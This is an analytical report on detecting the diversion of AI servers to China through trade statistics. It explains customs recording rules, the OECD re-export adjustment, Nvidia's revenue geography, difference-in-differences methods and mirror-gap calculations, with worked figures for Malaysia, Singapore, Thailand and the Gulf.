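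American exporters must also state a country of ultimate destination, which is where they expect the goods to be used or processed further. If a company in California sends a server to a warehouse in Singapore for a known customer in Malaysia, it should declare Malaysia. The rule is meant to record where the goods end up, but the exporter can only go by what the buyer has disclosed.

### One server, three routes

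To see the effect of these rules, suppose a server made in Taiwan passes through Malaysia and ends up in Thailand. Suppose also that everyone files honest declarations and that the Taiwanese exporter knows only about the Malaysian buyer unless the goods are in transit.

| Route | Taiwan's exports | Malaysia's figures | Thailand's imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported into Malaysia, then re-exported | To Malaysia | Import from Taiwan, re-export to Thailand | From Taiwan |
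| Held in a Malaysian free zone, then sent on | To Malaysia | The same two entries under general trade, neither under strict special trade | From Taiwan |
| Moved through Malaysia in transit | To Thailand | Nothing | From Taiwan |

Thailand records the import the same way in each case, so its import table can't show whether Malaysia was involved. Malaysia records the second leg only if someone formally imported the server there or it waited in a zone that the statistics cover. If the server passed through Malaysia in transit, only Taiwan's published figures show where it was heading.

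A diverter can combine these routes. For example, a Taiwanese exporter declares a sale to Malaysia, and a freight agent at the port books the server onward to another country without clearing it through Malaysian customs. Taiwan then reports an export that Malaysia never reports as an import. Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule covers transit, so an honest agent would file a permit application with the authorities, but trade statistics would not include it.

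Honest traders produce the same pattern when their plans change at sea. For this reason the difference between two countries' figures needs careful handling.

### What the OECD adjustment removes

Economists usually regard re-exports as a nuisance, because the same product is counted as an export twice, once from a country that didn't make it. The OECD's Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics dataset corrects for this. It covers about 200 economies and more than 5,500 products, so it looks ideal for tracking AI servers.

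In 2024, the semiconductor exports to Mexico reported by the United States and the semiconductor imports from the United States reported by Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion. Many of the chips came from other countries and passed through the United States. Following the manual, American statisticians counted these chips as exports to Mexico, while Mexican statisticians listed them under the countries that had made them.

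To fix such cases, the OECD identifies or estimates re-exports and assigns them to the producing country. The method depends on what each country reports:

1. If the value, destination and origin of the re-exports are all available, the OECD can move them directly.
2. If only the origin is missing, the OECD infers the most likely producer from trade patterns.
3. If a country reports no re-exports, the OECD looks for "symmetric asymmetries", which are matching gaps that suggest goods passed through a third country. It then estimates both the value and the origin.

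The Taiwanese server that went through Singapore to Malaysia illustrates the matching gaps. Suppose the reseller paid $400,000 for it and charged $420,000, with no freight costs. Singapore reports a $420,000 export to Malaysia that Malaysia doesn't list under Singapore. Malaysia reports a $420,000 import from Taiwan that Taiwan doesn't list under Malaysia. The gaps are equal in size and opposite in direction, so Singapore was probably in the middle. The raw figures include $820,000 of exports for one machine, and the adjustment leaves a single flow from Taiwan to Malaysia.

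The adjustment is a clear improvement for economists studying who produces what, but it removes the hub, which is the part that interests someone looking for diversion. If the reseller had sent the server to China and declared it, the adjusted data would show Taiwan supplying China, with no sign of Singapore.

The OECD also publishes a total balanced value, which includes re-exports. But it reconciles the exporter's and importer's figures into one number, which removes the disagreement between them. The dataset also corrects misclassified products, though two countries' use of different codes for the same trade may be a clue to diversion.

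Some of the adjustment is guesswork, particularly for the places most relevant to chip diversion. The OECD reports that only about 30% of countries give the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20% also give the origin. It says it infers re-exports for Singapore, a hub, from gaps in the data, although Singapore publishes its own re-export figures. Presumably those figures lack the detail that the method needs. The release described in January 2026 also stops at 2024, so it misses the jump in Malaysia's trade in spring 2025.

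The balanced data can still provide a baseline. If re-exports already made up a large share of a hub's computer trade in 2019, for example, onward shipments in 2025 are less surprising. The underlying national figures remain the better source for the shipments themselves.

### Singapore in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts once seemed to offer an easier way to spot diversion than customs statistics. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore, 18% of its $130.5 billion total. Singapore has few data centres that could use so much hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model that January, the leaders of a US House committee on China called for strict licensing of sales to countries such as Singapore unless they cracked down on shipments to China.

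The 18% figure was based on billing location, because Nvidia at the time assigned revenue to the country where it sent the bill. TrendForce noted that Nvidia therefore did not have to disclose where its GPUs physically went. Large customers often run purchasing for several regions through one office, and many had put that office in Singapore. An American cloud company could pay from Singapore for chips that travelled from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data centre in Texas.

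Merchandise trade statistics record goods crossing borders, regardless of who owns or pays for them. If a company in Singapore buys a server in Taiwan and has it delivered straight to Malaysia, Taiwan reports the export, Malaysia reports the import, and Singapore reports no trade in goods.

In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. Nvidia put the share at under 2% in its annual report and explained that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, while the products almost always went elsewhere. By the minister's figure, treating the 18% as deliveries overstates them at least eighteenfold.

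One per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was still $1.3 billion, enough to buy more than 3,000 eight-GPU servers at $400,000 each. The 1% figure may also leave out some hardware, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, and a server that one of them later sends to Singapore might not count as a delivery by Nvidia. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating servers that had allegedly gone from there to Malaysia, possibly for users in China. A Singaporean minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied them. The minister's figure explains the 18%, but it doesn't establish how many Nvidia chips entered Singapore. Import statistics are a better source for that.

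Singapore's share of the revenue Nvidia billed kept growing, reaching 22%, or about $10 billion, in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States.

Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as in its filing for the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Under this method, the American cloud company in the example moves from the Singapore line to the American one, even if its invoices still go to Singapore and its servers to Malaysia.

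| | The same purchase by an American cloud company |
|---|---|
| Where Nvidia booked the revenue until mid-2025 | Singapore |
| Where Nvidia books it now | United States |
| Where the invoice goes | Singapore |
| Where the servers end up | Malaysia |

The location of a buyer's headquarters is closer to what American regulators want to know, since the licence rules depend partly on who owns the buyer. But it is an even poorer guide than invoices to where a chip is, and a front company set up in Singapore or Malaysia would still count as a local customer.

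Nvidia reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the quarter to July 2026 and assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook for the following quarter. The outlook is a forecast of the company's own sales, so if a Malaysian reseller passes a server on to Shanghai, Nvidia's revenue from China stays the same.

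## Reading import surges in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Gulf

Monthly trade figures, unlike Nvidia's accounts, can show when a hub starts receiving far more AI hardware than before. Such a surge takes a few minutes to find in a public database, but it is harder to explain. The US controls of October 2022 came just before a worldwide boom in building AI data centres, and either could have sent more servers to places like Malaysia.

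### Building a series and a baseline

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the product codes and the reporting country. For Southeast Asia that usually means Taiwan's exports under headings 8471 and 8473, or the narrower codes within them.
2. Collect several years of monthly values, and weights where the country publishes them.
3. Set a baseline, which is the trade one would expect without diversion.
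4. Mark the dates when governments announced new rules as well as the dates when the rules took effect, because buyers often act on the announcement.
5. Compare the hub with other destinations, and AI hardware with products that the rules leave alone.

The hardest part of reading an import surge is choosing the baseline. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier removes most seasonal patterns, but not the effect of the Lunar New Year, when Taiwanese factories close. The holiday fell in late January in 2025 and in mid-February in 2026. *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics January 2026* (Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to the ASEAN countries rose 62% in January from a year earlier, while the February rise was only 32% (Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center, 2026). Over the two months combined, they rose about 47%. Taiwan's exports to the whole world rose 44.5% over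 the same period (Taipei Times, 2026), so most of the apparent January surge disappears when the two months are combined and compared with total exports.

Rising prices can also make imports measured in dollars grow even if the number of servers stays the same. Oxford Economics (2026) found that chip exports from Taiwan, South Korea, mainland China, Japan and Singapore rose 80.7% by value in March 2026 but only 28.3% by volume, which implies that the average value per unit went up by about 41% in a year. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan's export prices were rising at their fastest pace in nearly four years, and that manufacturers were buying early to avoid paying more later.

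A baseline should also allow for growth in overall trade in the product. Taiwan's worldwide exports of computing products, including servers, almost doubled from a year earlier in January and February 2026, to $18.2 billion. A hub whose server imports doubled in value over the same period was therefore growing at about the same rate as Taiwan's total exports of these products.

### Comparing one change with another

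Economists handle this with difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under study. Taiwan's exports in May 2026 provide a simple example. Hsu (2026), in *AI drives exports to near record high*, gives the total as $78.48 billion, up 51.7% in a year. Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics May 2026* (2026) gives the ASEAN part as $18.77 billion, up 90.8%. The growth rates imply the values for May 2025:

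| Taiwan's exports, all goods | May 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ASEAN | $9.8 billion | $18.8 billion | 90.8% |
| Everywhere else | $41.9 billion | $59.7 billion | 42.5% |

If exports to ASEAN had grown by 42.5%, the rate elsewhere, they would have reached $14.0 billion, which is $4.8 billion less than the actual figure. Attributing the difference to diversion assumes that demand in Southeast Asia would otherwise have grown as fast as demand elsewhere. That is doubtful because the region has many new data centres. The figures also cover all goods, from servers to plastics.

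A second comparison, between products, can remove changes that affect everything a country buys. Suppose that exports multiply as follows after a new rule:

| | To the hub | To comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | ×8 | ×2 |
| Laptops | ×2 | ×1 |

Sales of AI servers grew four times as much in the hub as elsewhere. But laptop sales, which the rule doesn't cover, also grew twice as much there, perhaps because the hub's economy was booming. Dividing four by two gives the triple difference, a doubling that is specific to AI servers in the hub.

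Storage units, network switches and transformers can be a better comparison for AI server imports than laptops, which reflect a country's general demand for computers. A working data centre needs this supporting equipment, while a reseller who forwards servers to China mostly doesn't. If imports of AI servers rise and imports of the supporting equipment stay flat, onward shipment becomes somewhat more likely.

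### The precedent from Russia

The best-known use of triple differences on diverted trade concerns Russia. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) studied how exports from the European Union and the United Kingdom changed after the sanctions of March 2022. They suspected that goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with it. Russia had stopped publishing its trade statistics, so they used the exporting countries' monthly figures for every six-digit product code from January 2017 to December 2022.

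In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

ln(exports) = β × (hub × sanctioned product × after sanctions) + importer-month effect + product-month effect + importer-product effect + error

Each term in brackets equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change in shipments of sanctioned goods to the suspected hubs after the sanctions. The importer-month effect controls for anything that raised a country's overall imports in a given month. The product-month effect controls for worldwide swings in demand or prices for a product, and the importer-product effect controls for a country's lasting demand for that product. A β of 0.26 would mean about 30% more trade than the other terms predict, since e^0.26 is about 1.30.

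Total exports to the three countries rose by between 50% and 252%, and exports of sanctioned goods rose by an extra 30% compared with other goods. Looking only at the totals would overstate the effect specific to sanctioned goods, because exports of unsanctioned goods surged too. Some of those unsanctioned goods may also have been going to Russia, since many Western companies had left the Russian market voluntarily, so the 30% probably underestimates total rerouting. The added exports of sanctioned goods equalled only around 10% of the lost direct trade with Russia, although the share was high for more than 200 individual products.

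Before March 2022, sanctioned and unsanctioned goods followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) extended the data to the end of 2023 and found an extra rise of 20% to 45%, depending on the type of good. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. About half of the abnormal exports never appeared in the destination's import records, a discrepancy that only a mirror comparison can reveal.

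The method works less well for AI chips. Chupilkin and colleagues had 2,182 product codes at least partly under sanctions and 1,808 codes for unrelated goods. An analyst of AI hardware has three or four codes, each covering both controlled and uncontrolled products. Buyers also had little warning of the sanctions on Russia and could not stock up first, whereas the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, four months before its main requirements were due to take effect.

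The most serious difference is that Malaysia was building AI data centres at the same time. The importer-month effect would remove a general boom in Malaysia's imports, and the product-month effect would remove the worldwide boom in AI servers. The remainder is Malaysia's own unusual demand for AI servers, which includes both the servers that stay in its data centres and any that leave for China, and a larger dataset would not separate the two.

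Readings of raw totals like Robin Brooks's are sometimes right, though. Brookings looked at the same exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus without a statistical model and concluded that they were too large to be meeting domestic demand, but acknowledged that the evidence was circumstantial. The argument is persuasive for a small economy that suddenly buys huge quantities of ordinary European goods, but weaker for Malaysia, where one large data centre can use billions of dollars' worth of servers.

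### Searching for hubs nobody has named

Difference-in-differences needs a suspected hub to start with. Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022), in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*, offer a method that does not. Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign producer sells abroad too cheaply, and producers sometimes avoid them by sending goods through a third country. For each product and month, Barbaglia and colleagues add up the trade on every two-step route between the producer and the European Union:

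index = sum over all third countries of (exports from producer to third country + exports from third country to the EU)

A rise in the index after the EU imposes a duty suggests rerouting. In a test on 18 products, 14 of which the EU had investigated for circumvention, the index flagged 86% of the investigated flows, which would be 12 of the 14. The sample included only four uninvestigated products, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms, and an investigation doesn't prove that anyone evaded a duty.

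For AI chips, the index could treat Taiwan as the producer and China as the destination, and cover every possible hub. It would then capture shipments rerouted through a country nobody was watching instead of Malaysia. But because it adds the two legs together, a billion dollars of servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia would raise it even if nothing went on to China. Using the smaller of the two legs would avoid this, but would miss hardware that smugglers hid under another code on the second leg.

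### The Malaysian surge of spring 2025

Most public discussion of AI chips in trade data has been about Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems (everything in heading 8471) to Malaysia were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $401.9 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. These exports jumped in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its export controls.

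The same March 2025 figure produces very different headlines depending on the base:

| Compared with | Base | Increase in dollars | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $401.9 million | $1.47 billion | 366% |
| March 2023 | $3.4 million | $1.87 billion | 55,117% |

The percentage increase is 150 times larger for the 2023 comparison, but the dollar increase is only 27% larger. All of March 2023's trade was worth eight or nine AI servers at $400,000 each, so one more order of that size would have doubled the base and halved the percentage. Rounding the base also changes the percentage, from about 55,800% at $3.35 million to about 54,200% at $3.45 million. Dollar increases, or averages over several months, are more informative when trade starts from almost nothing.

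Exports of computer parts, under heading 8473, also rose, from $15 million in March 2024 to $60.8 million a year later. That is about 3% of the amount for computer systems. The small share may mean that Malaysia was buying finished servers rather than loose accelerator boards, but Taiwanese exporters may also be recording boards as "other units" under 8471.80, which would put them in the computer systems figure.

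### What the "GPU imports" were

A second set of numbers spread faster. An account on X called kakashiii111 compiled them from Taiwanese government data, and Nenni (2025), in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, reposted them on an industry forum as Malaysia's imports of GPUs:

| Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.82 billion | $68 million |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion | $106 million |
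| 2024 | $4.88 billion | $406 million |
| January to April 2025 | $6.45 billion | $1.61 billion |

The monthly totals for 2025 were $1.12 billion, $0.63 billion, $1.96 billion and $2.74 billion. They vary widely, so their average, which was about four times the average for 2024, is a more reliable measure of the surge than any single month.

The post doesn't name its product codes. Lennart Heim credited the same account when he pointed to subheading 8471.80, which suggests that the totals include it. But the post's $1.96 billion for March is more than the $1.87 billion that Tom's Hardware found for all of heading 8471. Adding the parts in heading 8473 gives $1.93 billion, within 2% of the post's figure. So the totals probably combine the two headings, or else come from a version of Taiwan's table that the government had revised or that included re-exports.

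The totals for 2022 average $68 million a month. That was before demand for AI servers took off, so a good part of the early trade was presumably ordinary computer equipment. The increase since then is much easier to attribute to AI hardware, because few ordinary products could add more than a billion dollars a month so quickly.

TrendForce's figure for computer systems in March 2025, $2.40 billion, is higher than Tom's Hardware's, but its figure for a year earlier, $161 million, is lower. TrendForce more likely printed April's numbers under the wrong month than counted more customs codes, which would have raised the figures for both years. Its article appeared on 12 May, when the April data had just come out. If TrendForce did mislabel the month, computer systems alone were worth $2.40 billion in April, and the other $340 million or so in the circulated total came from somewhere else.

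Like TrendForce, Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) reported Taiwan's exports to Malaysia as Malaysian imports. Its headline figure compares single months of 2025 with the same months of 2023. Malaysia's actual imports would include servers from other countries, such as the United States, and exclude any that were rerouted before clearing Malaysian customs.

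kakashiii111 compared the February to April total of $5.33 billion with Nvidia's expected revenue of $43 billion for the quarter, and concluded that Malaysia accounted for about 13% of it. The division actually gives 12.4%, but the comparison has a bigger problem. A server's price includes memory, processors, a chassis and the assembler's profit, little of which goes to Nvidia, and some of the goods may have contained no Nvidia chips at all.

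### Stockpiling, data centres or onward shipment

The most innocent explanation for the spring surge is that buyers were building data centres and wanted their servers before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May. Even then, much of the demand could have been Chinese, because Chinese companies were renting computing power in the region. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that their demand fuelled the building boom in Malaysia and Indonesia.

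The other explanation is that some of the servers were on their way to China, as US officials already suspected. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Shipments then rose to a new record in April. When Heim drew attention to the data, he said the surge could be either a rush before the deadline or processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere.

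Imports in the months after the deadline could in principle help to distinguish stockpiling from diversion. They should dip after a rush to stockpile, because buyers already have what they need, whereas steady forwarding of servers to China should continue until someone stops it. The circulated GPU series ends in April 2025, but Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia set an upper limit on its later exports of AI hardware there.

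According to Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center (2026), those exports were worth $2.5 billion in December 2025 and $2.71 billion in January 2026. Both totals are below the $2.74 billion of "GPUs" in April 2025, so AI hardware shipments must have been below their April peak in both months. The fall was probably substantial, because the totals also include a good deal besides AI hardware, such as ordinary chips for Malaysia's packaging plants.

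Malaysia's own figures fit this pattern. Servers that businesses buy generally count as capital goods. Imports of capital goods fell 18.3% between May 2025 and May 2026, to 18.5 billion ringgit, a drop of 4.2 billion ringgit or roughly $1 billion (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026). Capital goods include many kinds of machinery, but it would be odd for the category to shrink if server imports were still at the level of the previous spring.

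The dip in shipments after the deadline fits the stockpiling explanation, but a drop in diversion could also have produced it, because Malaysia's permit rule started on 14 July 2025, only two months after the deadline. The series can show that shipments surged before the deadline and later fell back, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia in the autumn of 2025 also look ordinary when compared with its exports elsewhere. In September, exports to ASEAN rose 34% and those to the United States 51.6%, while exports to Mexico, where Taiwanese firms assemble servers, almost quadrupled, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In November, exports to ASEAN grew 31.5%, according to Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics November 2025* (2025). Exports to Europe rose 36.8%, with Ireland, Finland, the Czech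 Republic and Germany buying more technology products, according to OCAC News. Few people suspect Finland of diverting GPUs to China, so similar growth in exports to Europe and ASEAN is more likely to come from worldwide demand for servers.

### Singapore overtakes Malaysia

By spring 2026 the surge had moved. The table shows Taiwan's exports of all goods, in billions of dollars. The last column is the ASEAN total minus Malaysia and Singapore.

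| Month | Malaysia | Singapore | Rest of ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 3.50 |
| November 2025 | 2.88 | 3.16 | 3.92 |
| December 2025 | 2.50 | 4.43 | 3.78 |
| January 2026 | 2.71 | 5.89 | 4.80 |
| March 2026 | 3.84 | 8.08 | 4.54 |
| May 2026 | 3.46 | 9.50 | 5.82 |

Taiwan's exports to Singapore almost tripled between September and May, while those to Malaysia rose by 13%, so anyone watching only Malaysia would have missed nearly all of the increase. The figures come from a series of monthly summaries of Taiwan's trade database that includes the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics March 2026* (2026). The May summary gives Singapore's total trade with Taiwan as $10.02 billion, which is less than the sum of exports and imports and identical to the March total, so it was probably not updated. The May export figure looks sound because it is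 consistent with the ASEAN total.

These are totals for all goods, and Singapore is a distribution centre for ordinary chips as well as servers. Taiwan's worldwide exports of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, rose 185.5% in January and February 2026, apparently mostly because of higher prices. If Singapore's distributors were buying more expensive memory, Taiwan's exports to Singapore would jump even with no increase in AI server shipments. Monthly series for 8471.50 and 8471.80, and for memory chips (8542.32), would help to distinguish between these explanations.

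Singapore has so few data centres that it is less plausible there than in Malaysia that all the imports stayed in the country. The main innocent explanation is lawful resale. Singapore's non-oil re-exports grew 51.4% in January 2026, and its electronic re-exports grew 69.4%, which Enterprise Singapore (2026) attributed partly to a low base the year before. Re-exports to Thailand rose 270.8% and those to Taiwan 163.7%. In December 2025, re-exports of personal computers and of computer parts both more than doubled, while re-exports to Malaysia grew only 21.2% (Enterprise Singapore, 2026).

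The growth continued into the summer. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore's External Trade* (2026) reports that non-oil re-exports rose 60.3% in June and 51.3% in July. Much of what arrived in Singapore was evidently re-exported. The import surge doesn't show whether any of these goods went to a buyer who needed a licence and lacked one.

Nvidia's Singapore revenue is no better a measure of the goods involved. The company booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, CNA reports, including some sales in Taiwan and China. By comparison, Taiwan's exports of all goods to Singapore were running at roughly $40 billion to $50 billion a year in late 2025.

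### Thailand

Public data on Thailand are thin. thailandedition's *Taiwan-Thailand Trade Hits Record High in Q1/2026* (2026) reports that trade between the two grew 47.8% in the first quarter of 2026, but the figure combines imports and exports and covers all products. Based on the last column of the table, Thailand received at most $5.8 billion of Taiwanese goods in May 2026. This limit is loose because the figure also covers Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and several smaller economies.

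Thailand's total imports are even less useful. They rose 45% in April 2026, according to Bangkok Bank's *Thailand's Export Boom Masks a Record Trade Deficit* (2026), but fuel imports rose 128.6%, and crude oil was the largest single cause of the wider trade deficit. Imports of electronic components and machinery also rose, partly because Thai factories used them to make goods for export. Exports of computers and components grew nearly 69% that month.

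Some official statements about Thai "transshipment" concern Chinese goods sent through Thailand to the United States to avoid American tariffs, not chips diverted to China. *Thai exports jump most in four years on AI-led electronics boom* (The Phuket News, 2026) attributes the January surge to demand for AI electronics rather than to such goods. This is not evidence for or against Nvidia servers having left Thailand for China.

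The argument that servers stay in Thailand rests on the country's data centres. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* counts more than 60 in operation and about 30 under construction. In May 2026 Thailand's Board of Investment approved three projects worth a combined 913 billion baht, roughly $29 billion. Approvals show what investors intend to build, and the servers may arrive years later, so analysts would have to match a surge in early 2026 with centres that were already close to completion.

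Singapore's re-exports suggest that Taiwan's figures for Thailand also miss some servers, because Taiwan may record servers resold to Thai buyers through Singapore as exports to Singapore. An analyst can measure the flow into Thailand more fully by adding Singapore's re-exports to Thailand to Taiwan's direct exports, or by using Thailand's import data by country of origin.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

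The Gulf has received less of this kind of attention, and there seems to be no widely cited monthly series comparable to Malaysia's. The Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center covers only Southeast Asia, so anyone studying the Gulf has to query Taiwan's database for each country and add American exports, both domestic and foreign, under the same codes. American figures may matter more for the Gulf than for Southeast Asia, since a server assembled in Texas for a customer in Abu Dhabi would not appear in Taiwan's exports.

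The UAE and Saudi Arabia also need a different baseline, because the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country since November 2023. Lawful shipments should therefore have risen in steps as Washington approved them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. At about $50,000 a chip, each authorisation could add up to $1.75 billion to the trade figures, enough to look like a surge in a country that had bought little AI hardware before.

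The United States loosened its rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026, so an increase in the country's imports from August onwards would be expected. A surge that began earlier and went well beyond the known authorisations would be more suspicious, though the analyst would first have to rule out unannounced US licences.

Dubai is a large re-export centre for ordinary electronics, so the UAE's import figures under heading 8471 include many computers bound for other markets. Saudi Arabia is much less of a trading centre, and a surge there is probably better evidence of local demand. Import figures alone don't show what later left either country.

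### Waiting for the effect of the November 2026 rule

As of early December 2026, the trade data show no sign of the new licence rule or of Nvidia's reported pause. The latest Taiwanese figures cover October, when exports rose 58.9% from a year earlier to a record $96.76 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). RTTNews' *Taiwan Trade Surplus Grows In October* (2026) reports that exports in the category that includes servers rose 72.9%. Malaysia's imports of all goods rose 54.4% in the same month, according to The Insider's *Экспорт Малайзии вырос на 61% и достиг рекордного уровня* (2026), a Russian-language report on the official figures. Trade was growing quickly right up to the rule, so the rule's effect will have to be measured against a rising trend.

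Taiwan should publish November's totals within days, but they will be of little use. The US Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November and the Financial Times reported the pause on 26 November, by which time most of the month's servers had probably left Taiwan. Figures for December to February will be more useful, although a separate licence deadline complicates them. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to apply, and shipments could recover afterwards if Washington grants enough licences.

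Comparing exports to Brazil could help separate the effect of the rule from that of Nvidia's pause in response. The rule covers Brazil, but reports of the pause mention only the four Southeast Asian countries. If exports of AI servers to those four fall sharply while exports to Brazil hold steady, Nvidia's decision is the more likely cause. Brazil's trade may be too small and irregular for a firm conclusion.

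Import figures will also fall when lawful projects are cancelled. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. CNA reports that some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit and that ByteDance may drop the deal. If Aolani cancels its server orders, the figures will fall by as much as if the authorities had stopped a smuggling ring of equal size.

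The more revealing change may appear in countries the rule leaves out. In the Russian case, new routes emerged within two to four months. If the same happened here, Taiwan's server exports to places that had bought few before would show an unexplained rise between January and March 2027.

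## Comparing exporter and importer records

The evidence for import surges in Malaysia and Singapore comes almost entirely from Taiwan's export records. A mirror comparison with the importers' records can test whether the goods arrived. In the Russian case, about half of the abnormal exports were missing from the importers' records. A similar shortfall in AI servers would suggest that shipments had left their declared route. But honest trade produces mismatches too, and most research on these mismatches concerns tariff fraud, where traders lie for different reasons.

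### Calculating the mirror gap

Call the exporter-reported value X and the importer-reported value M. Since M usually includes freight and insurance and X doesn't, an analyst first takes these costs out of M. If c is their cost as a share of the goods' value, then

gap = M ÷ (1 + c) − X

The gap is zero when the two records agree, negative when the importing country recorded less than the exporting country, and positive when it recorded more.

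A gap in dollars gives an idea of how many servers might be involved, but it is a poor way to compare a large trade route with a small one. Analysts use logarithms for that:

log gap = ln(M) − ln(X) − ln(1 + c)

A log gap of −0.10 means the importing country recorded about 10% less than the exporting country. The log gap is −0.69 if the importing country recorded half as much and +0.69 if it recorded twice as much.

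The formula fails when only one country has a record, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. In *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations*, a guide for customs officials published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier (2023) call an import without a matching export an "orphan import" and an export without a matching import a "lost export". They advise analysts to keep both kinds, because leaving them out discards many of the suspicious cases.

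The freight adjustment should be much smaller for AI servers than for most goods. *Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?* (Stan, Linsi and Mügge) cites an OECD estimate that freight and insurance average 6.5% of the value of goods traded between the United States and China. At an assumed air freight rate of $10 per kilogram, shipping a $390,000 server that weighs 130 kilograms would cost $1,300, or about 0.3% of its value, and insurance would add a little more. For a $600 laptop weighing 2 kilograms, freight at the same rate would be 3.3% of its value.

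The choice of rate can create a gap on its own. If the true cost is 0.5% and an analyst removes 6.5%, the result would be a shortfall of about $275 million on the $4.88 billion figure that circulated for Taiwan's 2024 "GPU" exports to Malaysia. That is equivalent to nearly 700 servers at $400,000 each. A rate of 1% or less is more sensible for servers and accelerator boards.

### Why honest records disagree

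Mismatches are common in ordinary trade. Grigoriou, Kalizinje and Raballand write in *How helpful are mirror statistics for Customs reform?* that freight and insurance should put the ratio of M to X between about 1.06 and 1.20. They cite David Hummels and Volodymyr Lugovskyy's study of 17,790 pairs of countries in 1997, in which barely half of the trade flows had a believable ratio. Many ratios were below 1, which would imply negative transport costs.

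| Cause | What happens | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Goods leave in one month and arrive in the next | Negative while trade is growing, positive while it is shrinking |
| Partner country | The importer names the country of origin and the exporter names the last destination it knows of | Positive between the maker and the final buyer, negative between the hub and the final buyer |
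| Product codes | The exporter and the importer choose different codes | Negative under one code, positive under the other |
| Exchange rates | Each office converts its own currency into dollars | Either direction, usually small |
| Secrecy | An office moves a company's trade to an unspecified code or partner to protect its business | Negative if the importing country does it, positive if the exporting country does |
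| Free zones | One country counts goods in free zones and the other doesn't | Negative if the importing country leaves them out |

Timing matters a great deal when trade is as uneven as Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were in early 2025. Suppose that Malaysian customs recorded every dollar of the "GPU" shipments in the circulated series, but a fifth of each month's shipments arrived in the following month:

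| Month | Taiwan's exports | Malaysia would record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $0.63 billion | $0.73 billion | +16% |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | $1.69 billion | −14% |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | $2.58 billion | −6% |

No hardware is missing in this example, but the March records alone would show a gap of more than $260 million. Over a full year, the only timing effect left is the difference between the value of goods in transit at the start of the year and at the end. That difference can still matter when trade grows quickly. Taiwan's exports of information technology and audio-visual products rose 89.5% in 2025, Focus Taiwan reported.

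Exporters and importers can create gaps just as large by classifying the same goods under different product codes. For 2023 the United States reported importing $2.72 billion of goods from Taiwan under 8471.80, the code for "other units" of computers. TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* ranks the world's exporters under the same code. Taiwan is not in the top five, and fifth-placed Malaysia exported $2.14 billion. If the ranking covers Taiwan, then Taiwan reported exporting less to the whole world than the United States alone reported importing from it. Some Taiwanese goods may have reached the United States through other countries, but the gap more likely arises because Taiwanese exporters and American importers use different codes for the same boards.

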